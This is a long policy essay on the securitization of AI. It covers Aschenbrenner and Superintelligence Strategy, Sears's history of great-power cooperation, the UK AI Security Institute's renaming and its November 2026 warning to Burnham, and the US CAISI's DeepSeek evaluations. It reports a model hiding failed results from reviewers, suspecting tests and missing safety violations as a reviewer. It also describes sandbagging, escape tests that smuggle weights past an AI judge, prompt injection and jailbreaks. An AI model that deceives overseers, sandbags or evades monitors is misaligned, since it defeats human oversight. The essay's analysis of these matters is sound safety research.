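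The arrangement may also be unstable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be far more dangerous. Aschenbrenner recommends this kind of protection, so a government that took his advice would undermine the stand-off. Hendrycks and colleagues face a milder form of the problem because they also want better security, to keep terrorists from stealing model weights. Defences that stop terrorists need not stop a major power, but securing the weights still conflicts with leaving projects open to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* does not class the scheme as racing, since mutual threats would slow both sides down.

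### Loss of control as a threat to the state

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses security language but still addresses misalignment, which some worry such language pushes aside. Hendrycks and colleagues count AI systems themselves as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists, and describe several ways people might lose control of them. For example, someone might deliberately release a dangerous agent, or companies and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI because those that refused would fall behind.

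The most alarming route to loss of control they describe is automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and each generation of AI would build the next faster than people could check the work. They think a state that attempted this at full speed would probably lose control.

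Rivalry makes the attempt more likely. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent to avoid falling behind. The overall risk also grows with the number of countries taking it. If three states each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

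Racing is therefore a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since each government may be acting sensibly given what it expects the other to do. Here security language does draw attention to a structural risk, but the proposed remedy is still to threaten a rival.

The fear of sabotage might keep a government from starting a reckless project, but it can't stop an economy from gradually handing its decisions to machines, because there is no single project to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to integrate AI carefully into military command, where the same competitive pressure could speed up the loss of human authority they warn about.

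### Sears on the great powers

The critics' historical argument comes from Nathan Sears, who asked in his doctoral thesis (University of Toronto, 2023) why states so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. A month after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, Deogin (2024) summarized Sears's thesis and applied it to the essays in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk discuss the subject.

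Sears studied ten attempts at macrosecuritization in humanity's name. Four concerned nuclear weapons: international control of atomic energy, proliferation, nuclear winter and the campaign to prohibit the weapons. The others concerned biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. According to Deogin, Sears found that such attempts failed when the great powers did not agree that humanity was in danger and that this danger took priority over their other concerns. In the serious failures, a narrative of national survival had prevailed over one of human survival. The attempts concerning the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons at least partly succeeded.

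This happened with atomic energy. After 1945 some of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted to put the technology under international control, and the United States proposed a version of this in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would not stop building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Both governments came to fear losing an arms race more than the weapons, and the scientists lost their influence.

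Deogin thinks Aschenbrenner is repeating this pattern. By Deogin's count, *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger from AI itself. These counts reflect the essays' emphasis but don't predict what a government would do after reading them.

Deogin has a more substantial objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a government mobilizes for national survival, gains a safe lead and then slows down. Deogin doubts that a security establishment would notice that it was ahead, or stop if it did. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist.

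Deogin also uses Aschenbrenner's premises to argue against him. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have a strong reason to strike before its rival finished building it. Both governments might then conclude that nobody could win the race and agree not to build superintelligence, provided each could monitor the other well enough. And if AGI is so expensive that building it takes a national mobilization, governments could delay it by not mobilizing.

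### How far the cases carry

In a reply to Deogin on the forum, Stephen Clare objected that governments respond to incentives and do not simply choose between stories. Aschenbrenner had expected a treaty to fail because cheating would be easy and the prize enormous, and Deogin admitted missing that paragraph. Clare added that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win for the sake of humanity's future. Aschenbrenner writes that he supports democracy because he does not know which values are right, and fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make one set of values permanent. Deogin replied that a national race would have the same effects whatever its motive. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner is too dismissive of cooperation but thought the critics still had to show that the alternative was safer, since an unstable agreement also carries risks.

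Sears's cases do not settle this. There are only ten, and the four nuclear cases share the same rivals and much of the same history, so they are not independent tests. The AI case was still unresolved when he finished the thesis. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Governments may speak of national survival because they are already bitter rivals over something with military value, in which case the rivalry would explain both the language and the failure to cooperate. By contrast, no country could expect to dominate its neighbours by keeping the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

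Sears counts an attempt as a failure if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. Deogin infers that national framings are dangerous by definition, because they lead to failure in this sense. But the definition cannot establish that national framings lead to failure, because that is a claim about causes.

Sears treats nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success for humanity, while Aschenbrenner cites it as proof of his own method, because the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear power and backed the rules with its military strength. Both descriptions are fair. The historical cases show that great powers sometimes cooperate against a shared danger, which is enough to refute the idea that a national race is inevitable. They are weaker evidence that different language would have prevented the failures.

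Speaking for humanity also has dangers. In response to an earlier article by Sears, from 2020, Hobson and Corry warned that a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. Colonial governments used to exclude people they called savages from "humanity" and "civilization". The word "humanity" can also hide large differences in how much people contribute to a danger and how exposed they are to it. As an extreme case, Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on dangerous inventions led him to consider surveillance of the whole planet.

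This objection applies to a global pause on AI, which would need inspectors with access to data centres everywhere and someone to decide what counts as a violation. It also applies to Aschenbrenner's proposal for an American-led alliance that would enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. Replacing "the nation" with "humanity" doesn't settle who would hold these powers or who could take them away.

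### A forecast that may fulfil itself

A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Leicht published *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He uses "securitization" more loosely than the Copenhagen School, to mean any transfer of decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials to the national-security establishment. *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both took such a transfer for granted, but Leicht doubted that it was under way. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. When President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits. The Chinese government seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than like arms manufacturers.

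Leicht also saw reasons for this to continue. The Manhattan Project needed public money because nobody could sell an atomic bomb, but investors were already paying for AI because it made useful products. Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted less government.

Leicht suggests that so many people predicted a government takeover partly because some of them stood to gain from one. A leading developer with secret government contracts would be hard for a newcomer to challenge, and defence suppliers profit from the belief that the Pentagon will soon buy a lot of AI. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product would regulate a weapon. Other organizations hear the prediction and rewrite their proposals to suit it, until officials hear everyone talking about security.

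The discussion then moves from whether the state should take over AGI development to how it should do so. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario where the US government controls AGI development and proposes seven features to make such a project safer. Planning for this scenario is sensible and doesn't amount to endorsing it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, goes further and calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win.

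Leicht's account of motives does not refute the forecasts, because people with an interest in a prediction can still be right. He also accepts that an external shock could overcome the obstacles he lists. He is more persuasive about the drawbacks of acting on the forecasts. Secrecy would keep outside experts from checking official claims about AI, and contracts and classified programmes are hard to undo. These are reasons not to act early on forecasts that might be wrong.

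By December 2026, the date Aschenbrenner had predicted for a government project had not yet passed, and the evidence was mixed. The leading American developers were still separate companies competing for customers and private capital, as Leicht had expected. But Leicht's view of the field as largely civilian was out of date, because Executive Order 14409 gave the director of the National Security Agency a role in deciding which models need special treatment. That role is well short of Aschenbrenner's Project, but it fits his broader prediction that the security agencies would become involved.

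The evidence on Aschenbrenner's view of China is less clear. He expected serious cooperation only after the United States had clearly won, but the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI in September 2026, when neither had won. A channel for reporting incidents is far from a treaty on superintelligence, so the agreement doesn't show that he was wrong about treaties. The claim that the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers is even harder to check, because a successful covert attack would look to outsiders like an ordinary engineering failure.

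## The UK institute, from renaming to its warning on control

In February 2025, British ministers changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tested advanced AI models, to the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy feared that the institute's new focus on perpetrators dangerously narrowed its work. Twenty-one months after the renaming, the institute's directors told the prime minister that AI might advance faster than people could control it.

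### The mandate of November 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, the month in which Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Both safety and security were in scope. The department expected the first tests to cover four areas:

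1. **Dual-use capabilities.** Could a model help someone commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, or run a disinformation campaign?
2. **Societal impacts.** Does it give biased answers, discriminate, invade privacy, manipulate people or damage trust in democracy?
3. **System safety and security.** Do its safeguards withstand people who try to break them?
4. **Loss of control.** Can it deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene?

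The second area fits the usual meanings of "AI security" least well, because an AI system can give biased answers without being attacked. Under the fourth area, the department also suggested tracking whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones, which might bring large advances in a short time. The institute's directors returned to that possibility in 2026. In a foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also raised the concern that AI could concentrate "unaccountable power" in a few hands.

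The institute was not a regulator. It would not certify models as safe or decide whether companies could release them, and it would rely on companies to share information voluntarily. From the beginning, the department justified the public expense partly on security grounds, arguing that only governments could run tests that needed very sensitive national-security knowledge. The department also wanted a tester free of commercial pressure.

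### What ministers changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government explained that the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples ranged from chemical weapons to fraud, and all involved people who mean harm.

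The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The press release also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. That partnership was less clearly new. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the institute's scientists were already working closely with the laboratory.

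The government also announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been among the four testing areas of 2023, so excluding it changed little, but bias and discrimination had been. The founding paper had named the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, among the groups whose work the tests would build on, and the organization now criticized the exclusion of bias.

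In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle assigned these subjects to other parts of the department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported remedies for bias, and a programme on AI assurance promoted safe adoption across the economy. Kyle did not say that either would test the most advanced models for bias, although the founding paper had planned such tests.

Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, he wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. These claims are hard to reconcile with an announcement that recast the institute and gave it a new team. Either the institute had never done much on bias, or the promise was not quite accurate.

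In Munich, the government said it expected the institute, besides its security work, to increase public confidence in AI, and so encourage businesses to adopt it and help the economy grow. On the same day it announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services. A separate government unit negotiated the deal, but the state was still seeking business benefits from a company whose products its institute tested.

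Within ten days, Kyle, the minister responsible for the renaming, had put misalignment back into his account of it. In a passage that appears in both of his documents of 24 February but not in the press release, he cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned Parliament that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people. He wrote that the country must not ignore this.

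### Had the focus always been on security?

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The tests that the institute chose to publicize nine months before the renaming partly support him, because they already looked much like its later remit. Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the institute's *Our fourth progress report* announced results from tests of publicly available models. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias.

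Hogarth's claim fits the mandate less well, because the founding paper listed societal impacts on a par with weapons and cybercrime. The claim also depends on a wide meaning of "security". Tests of autonomous systems examine what a model might do without human direction, which the press release's examples did not include. Hogarth was broadly right about the institute's practice if "security" includes the risk of a model escaping its operators, but a definition limited to criminals and hostile states would make him wrong about work the institute had already published.

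This also helps explain why the Center for AI Policy was worried. The group took the announcement's list of perpetrators as a description of the institute's future work, which was a natural reading. Hogarth and his colleagues seem to have understood "security" more broadly. The staff's later actions are the best evidence of which reading was right.

### Research on misalignment after the renaming

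The institute kept working on misalignment. In *Our Research Agenda*, published in 2025 under its new name, the AI Security Institute described itself as the world's largest government team working on AI "safety and security". It listed six kinds of risk, each with its own research: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

The Autonomous Systems team studied whether developers had enough control over their models and whether the models' aims matched human values closely enough. It distinguished a model's *capability* to get round its controls from its *propensity* to try. A model with the capability but not the propensity may be harmless for now, but a later version could behave differently.

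To test capability, the researchers broke down a dangerous act, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into the smaller abilities it would require. They built tests for each ability, often using imitation websites and computer networks. Their set for self-copying contained 50 tasks. In one, a model had to smuggle out another model's weights while completing a legitimate job and avoid detection by a language model serving as judge. This task tests both for misalignment and for the theft of model weights by an AI system.

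The team was particularly concerned about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do or would do during a test. It planned to study three versions:

- **Rare misbehaviour.** The model acts badly so seldom that a short test misses it. If it did so at random once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs would catch nothing about 90 percent of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.90.
- **Waiting.** The model behaves well until it finds evidence that the date is later than any test before release would be.
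- **Recognizing the test.** The model works out that somebody is examining it and deliberately does badly.

The proposed countermeasures included reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it has identified a possible test, and measuring activity inside the model that might indicate deception. The team also expected to study whether models could sabotage research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The institute handles these problems as a security specialist would, although none of them has a human culprit.

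The new criminal misuse team started with simpler methods. It wrote requests for help with crimes, including one for advice on embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing, and gave many rewordings of these requests to a range of models. Another language model then graded each reply as a substantial answer, an unsubstantial one or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only text and single questions, and measured only whether a model complied. The tests could not show whether an answer would help a criminal more than an internet search would, so the team planned experiments with human participants.

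A list of teams does not show how an organization divides its staff and money, and the criminal misuse team may have drawn people or attention away from other work. Still, the agenda describes completed tests as well as plans, and it covers misalignment in more detail than crime. The agenda's selection criteria help explain this. The institute gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, so a risk could qualify without threatening national security.

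The institute used similar terms for its first public summary of test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of work in areas "critical to national security and public safety". According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the results came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of the risks in real use. The directors' letter of November 2026 did look ahead, so its statements about uncertainty are important.

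### What became of the work on society

Research on societal effects also continued, though bias largely disappeared from it. In 2025, the AI Security Institute presented its work on societal resilience as new. Researchers would use data and interviews to track how people and businesses used AI, and look for large-scale problems such as people relying on AI too heavily, markets becoming unstable as many AI agents interact, and workers losing their jobs. Market instability of this kind is a structural risk, and securitization theory would not lead one to expect a body named for security to study it.

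The Human Influence team studied persuasion, emotional attachment to chatbots and subtler kinds of manipulation. In one experiment, humans and AI systems played a game in which a "detective" had to guess from a conversation the gender of another player, who might be lying. In a survey of over a thousand people, most British respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human. The AI Security Institute also lists a June 2026 benchmark from the team, RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask in any of five languages, in text or speech.

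Neither team's list of topics includes discrimination or the concentration of power that worried Donelan. The remaining topics often had a second justification related to security. The institute expected its research on influence to help with threats such as criminals who trick staff into giving up passwords, and it called a model's ability to deceive people a "critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". Research on bias had no such connection. Here the new language seems to have led less to a ban on social questions than to a preference for those that were useful to others' work on security.

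Not all of the institute's partners adopted the new vocabulary. In May 2026 the institute announced closer cooperation with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security".

### Calls for a ban and for rules

By autumn 2026 the argument in Westminster had moved from what the institute should study to whether the government should restrict AI development. In September more than 70 parliamentarians asked the government to ban superintelligence, and it refused. In securitization theory's terms, the parliamentarians presented a danger serious enough to justify prohibiting an entire line of technology, but ministers, the audience they most needed to persuade, did not accept the measure.

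Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, preferred international standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, recalled his 22 September commitment to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. It reported that AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage it, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing a model. That timing is awkward for the institute, which does much of its work by testing models around the time of release. By then, a company may have been using a dangerous model in its own research for months.

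The institute added that it did not want to impose requirements on developers and would help the industry develop good practice. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) described it as following a delicate path. Its expertise kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but calls for regulation were growing. An institute that depends on companies' cooperation has good reason to avoid threatening them with rules. That reluctance also limits how much its research can protect people if a company ignores its advice.

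### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham with a stronger warning on Sunday 29 November. The government published their four-page letter the next day, under the title *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and Burnham read this conclusion aloud to MPs. The directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain" about it.

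The directors began by arguing that companies' use of AI to build their next models was already speeding up development. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives two of their examples. AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The OpenAI figure measures how heavily the company uses AI, not how much faster it makes discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, notes that a person was still watching in the Anthropic example.

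The directors then addressed control, telling Burnham that developers have no known way of ensuring that a model consistently behaves as intended, a problem called misalignment. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as writing that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations". They saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would work on much more capable systems.

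Together these trends point towards the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues feared. As people became less able to check the work, developers would depend more on AI to check it.

The institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, show why that dependence is a worry. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it acted as the reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it read, and in 51 percent when it could also see the written reasoning. In 85 percent of runs, it suspected it was being tested. That suspicion makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, for the same reasons that had led the Autonomous Systems team to study sandbagging.

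The institute also gathered evidence about cyberattacks by measuring how long a cyber task AI could complete on its own, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The length had been doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, which is more than a fivefold increase per year, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still.

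These figures measure how much developers use AI, what models can do and how they behave in tests. Concluding from them that AI will escape control requires a judgement about where the trends lead. The directors said they were uncertain about that conclusion and about whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Their uncertainty is not a reason to dismiss the letter, because being unsure whether AI will stay under control is grounds for investigating the risk before developing it further.

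### Burnham's call for human control

Burnham received the letter during a different emergency. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, had taken its online services down on Thursday 26 November after a cyberattack. On Monday 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and its chair asked first about the attack.

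In the Liaison Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. About a minute later he said that the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office's announcement that day returned to the more cautious wording. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told the Commons that the government believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and AI-enabled, but, as Constantin reports, he declined to name an attacker.

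People could not make new claims or update existing ones online, but regular payments continued. Burnham said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. He told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could reflect victims recognizing AI's involvement sooner, though the rise is large for a single month.

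Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, then asked about both the danger of criminals and hostile states with better tools and that of companies beginning to use AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham answered by reading two passages from the letter. Between them, he remarked that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the institute, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own. The misattribution matters because the passage he had just read described the prospect as highly uncertain.

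Burnham said that humans had to remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls guardrails:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
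3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested to the committee that some might work inside the companies.
4. **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He wanted the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree these principles in a "Manchester Compact". Britain will hold the group's presidency in 2027, and Burnham will host its leaders in Manchester that November. He accepted that the world could not wait until then. The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026, and Burnham offered other governments its expertise. On 28 November he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak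 to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also ordered an investigation of the attack and a review of cyber defences in every government department. The recent Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Because this figure combines several purposes, it gives little indication of spending on misalignment. A cyber security bill already under way would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After the attack on the benefits system, ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether the bill's rules should also cover government services.

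Two days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). His advice connected the threat to people's daily lives more directly than a G20 agreement could.

The attack made Burnham's warning more vivid, but it was evidence of a different danger. If criminals or a foreign state used AI to break into the benefits system, that was misuse, and the AI may have done exactly what they asked. The attack doesn't show that AI systems are beginning to escape their developers' control. The two dangers are connected, since a model that can break into networks would be harder to contain if it acted against its operators. But reporting rules and a second bank account would not make such a model behave as intended. Burnham's office kept the subjects fairly separate, presenting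 the guardrails as international policy and the cyber measures as protection at home, but much of the press put both in the same headline or opening paragraph.

### The five questions in 2025 and 2026

| Question | February 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | Kyle, with support from the institute's chair | Burnham, quoting the institute's directors |
| What is the threat? | People who misuse AI; ten days later, also the models themselves | AI that outpaces human control, and people who use AI in cyberattacks |
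| What needs protection? | British citizens, their allies, institutions and way of life | Human control of AI, and public services in Britain |
| Who must accept? | Ministers for the new name; AI companies for access to models | G20 governments and AI companies; Parliament for the cyber bill |
| What measures follow? | A new team and the exclusion of bias | A cabinet committee, proposed standards and a proposed international compact |

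The largest change is in what needs protection. Kyle spoke of defending citizens and democratic values from those who would use AI against them, which divided people into "us" and "them". Burnham spoke of humans keeping control of a technology and of its benefits to humankind, which is close to the founding paper's concern with surprise to "the UK and humanity". The institute kept the name it received in Munich, but by late 2026 its main warning was about control, which had been on its list since 2023.

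The institute's role also grew between 2025, when ministers explained its purpose, and 2026, when the prime minister based his case on its judgement. The Paris School would expect this of a body whose evidence outsiders can check only in part. The institute says it cannot publish all its methods and aims because the work is sensitive. Publishing the letter at least let MPs compare the directors' hedges with the prime minister's account of them.

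Burnham's speech has the form of a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, since he described a great danger, a tipping point and a way to avoid it. But he also told MPs that he did not want to alarm anyone and that the outlook was not all "doom", and he chose the usual measures of cabinet government and diplomacy. He did not propose halting AI development or taking over a company, and his guardrails would permit superintelligence if people could control it. The ban that the 70 parliamentarians wanted would have been much closer to the exceptional measures described in securitization theory.

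By early December the appeal had not obliged any other government to act. Sears's research suggests that such an appeal depends on the great powers agreeing that the common danger comes first, and two of them will attend the meeting in Manchester. The third guardrail also needs either the companies' permission or a law that compels them, because the institute still cannot force a developer to admit inspectors.

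## The US institute and its three names

The American counterpart of the British institute has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after the British summit of November 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that writes technical standards for industry. Much of its turn towards national security came before the first renaming, under President Joe Biden.

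### National-security work under Biden

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive to the government's defence, intelligence and related agencies. He made the institute the government's main contact for AI companies that volunteered their models for testing, and gave it 180 days to seek early tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. Biden assigned classified testing of cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, and classified testing of nuclear capabilities to the Department of Energy.

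Four weeks later the Commerce Department announced a taskforce chaired by the institute, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to test whether models could be used in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and in conventional warfare.

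The institute's advice to companies had a similar emphasis. Its summer 2024 draft was titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, according to *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a response from the software trade association SIIA. "Dual-use" means that a model could serve both ordinary and harmful purposes.

The AI Safety Institute that President Donald Trump inherited already worked with military and intelligence agencies on weapons and hacking. But its instructions also covered what a model might do on its own, and its research partners still worked on fairness.

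### Lutnick's two uses of national security

The institute did much of its research with a consortium of companies, universities and non-profit groups, and the first change was to the standard agreement that members sign. In March 2025, a month after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety, *Wired* reported that a new version had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills the institute wanted members to bring. It had also dropped work on tracing the origin of synthetic images and text. The institute now asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias" and to help expand America's global position in AI. "Bias" in the agreement had referred mainly to unfair treatment of groups of people, but now referred to political slant.

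Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Two sentences later, he promised that American AI would remain "secure to our national security standards".

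Lutnick's complaint resembles Wæver's warning that officials can use the word "security" to put a policy beyond argument. He named no regulation, and the institute had never had the power to make one. He may have been thinking of Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on a defence production law from the Korean War to make developers report on their most powerful models. Trump had revoked it on his first day back in office. If Lutnick had stopped there, his statement would have been a fair example of desecuritization, but he then gave the institute six tasks, most of which concern security or foreign rivals:

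1. Write voluntary guidelines and standards for securing AI systems.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
3. Compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
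4. Look for weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways in or hidden behaviours that somebody can trigger.
5. Coordinate tests with the military, the intelligence agencies, the White House science office and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.
6. Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and make sure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

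Lutnick thus rejected national security as a reason to restrain American companies but adopted it as a reason to examine foreign ones. The institute would still test American models, but as a service to industry, for which it would be the "primary point of contact". That phrase closely follows Biden's memorandum, as does the division between unclassified tests at Commerce and classified ones elsewhere.

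Lutnick's three examples of "demonstrable" risks match the first dangers on Biden's list but omit the autonomous ones. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but the word "demonstrable" makes autonomous ones harder to include, because in 2025 it was much easier to demonstrate that a model could explain a chemical synthesis than that a future model might escape its developers. Covert behaviour appears only in the fourth task, which concerns adversaries' systems, although a misaligned American model could also behave covertly without any foreign government's involvement.

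People disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The tests for weapons and hacking survived, which supports Carson's view, but they now served the purposes Carvao described. The change looks smaller when the comparison starts from the 2024 memorandum rather than from the word "safety" in the institute's original name. By March 2026, the institute's own list of five priorities fitted Carvao's description quite well: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American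 AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries (NIST, 2026).

### The DeepSeek evaluations

The best-known products of the new mandate are two evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights. CAISI released the first on 30 September 2025. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

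In security tests using prompt injection, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow the planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

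NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented the models' weak security and censorship as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that Lutnick went further and called reliance on these models "dangerous and shortsighted".

Eric Hartford, who develops openly released models, objected that the evaluators had found no backdoor or hidden data transfer and had made ordinary weaknesses look like a foreign threat. This is a good objection to Lutnick's conclusion but a weaker one to the tests. A company that builds an agent on DeepSeek's model needs to know that strangers can hijack it, whatever the developer intended. But poor defences are not evidence of "malign foreign influence", and the evaluation presented the two together. The jailbreak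 results also matter less for a model with public weights, since anyone with the weights can train away the refusals instead.

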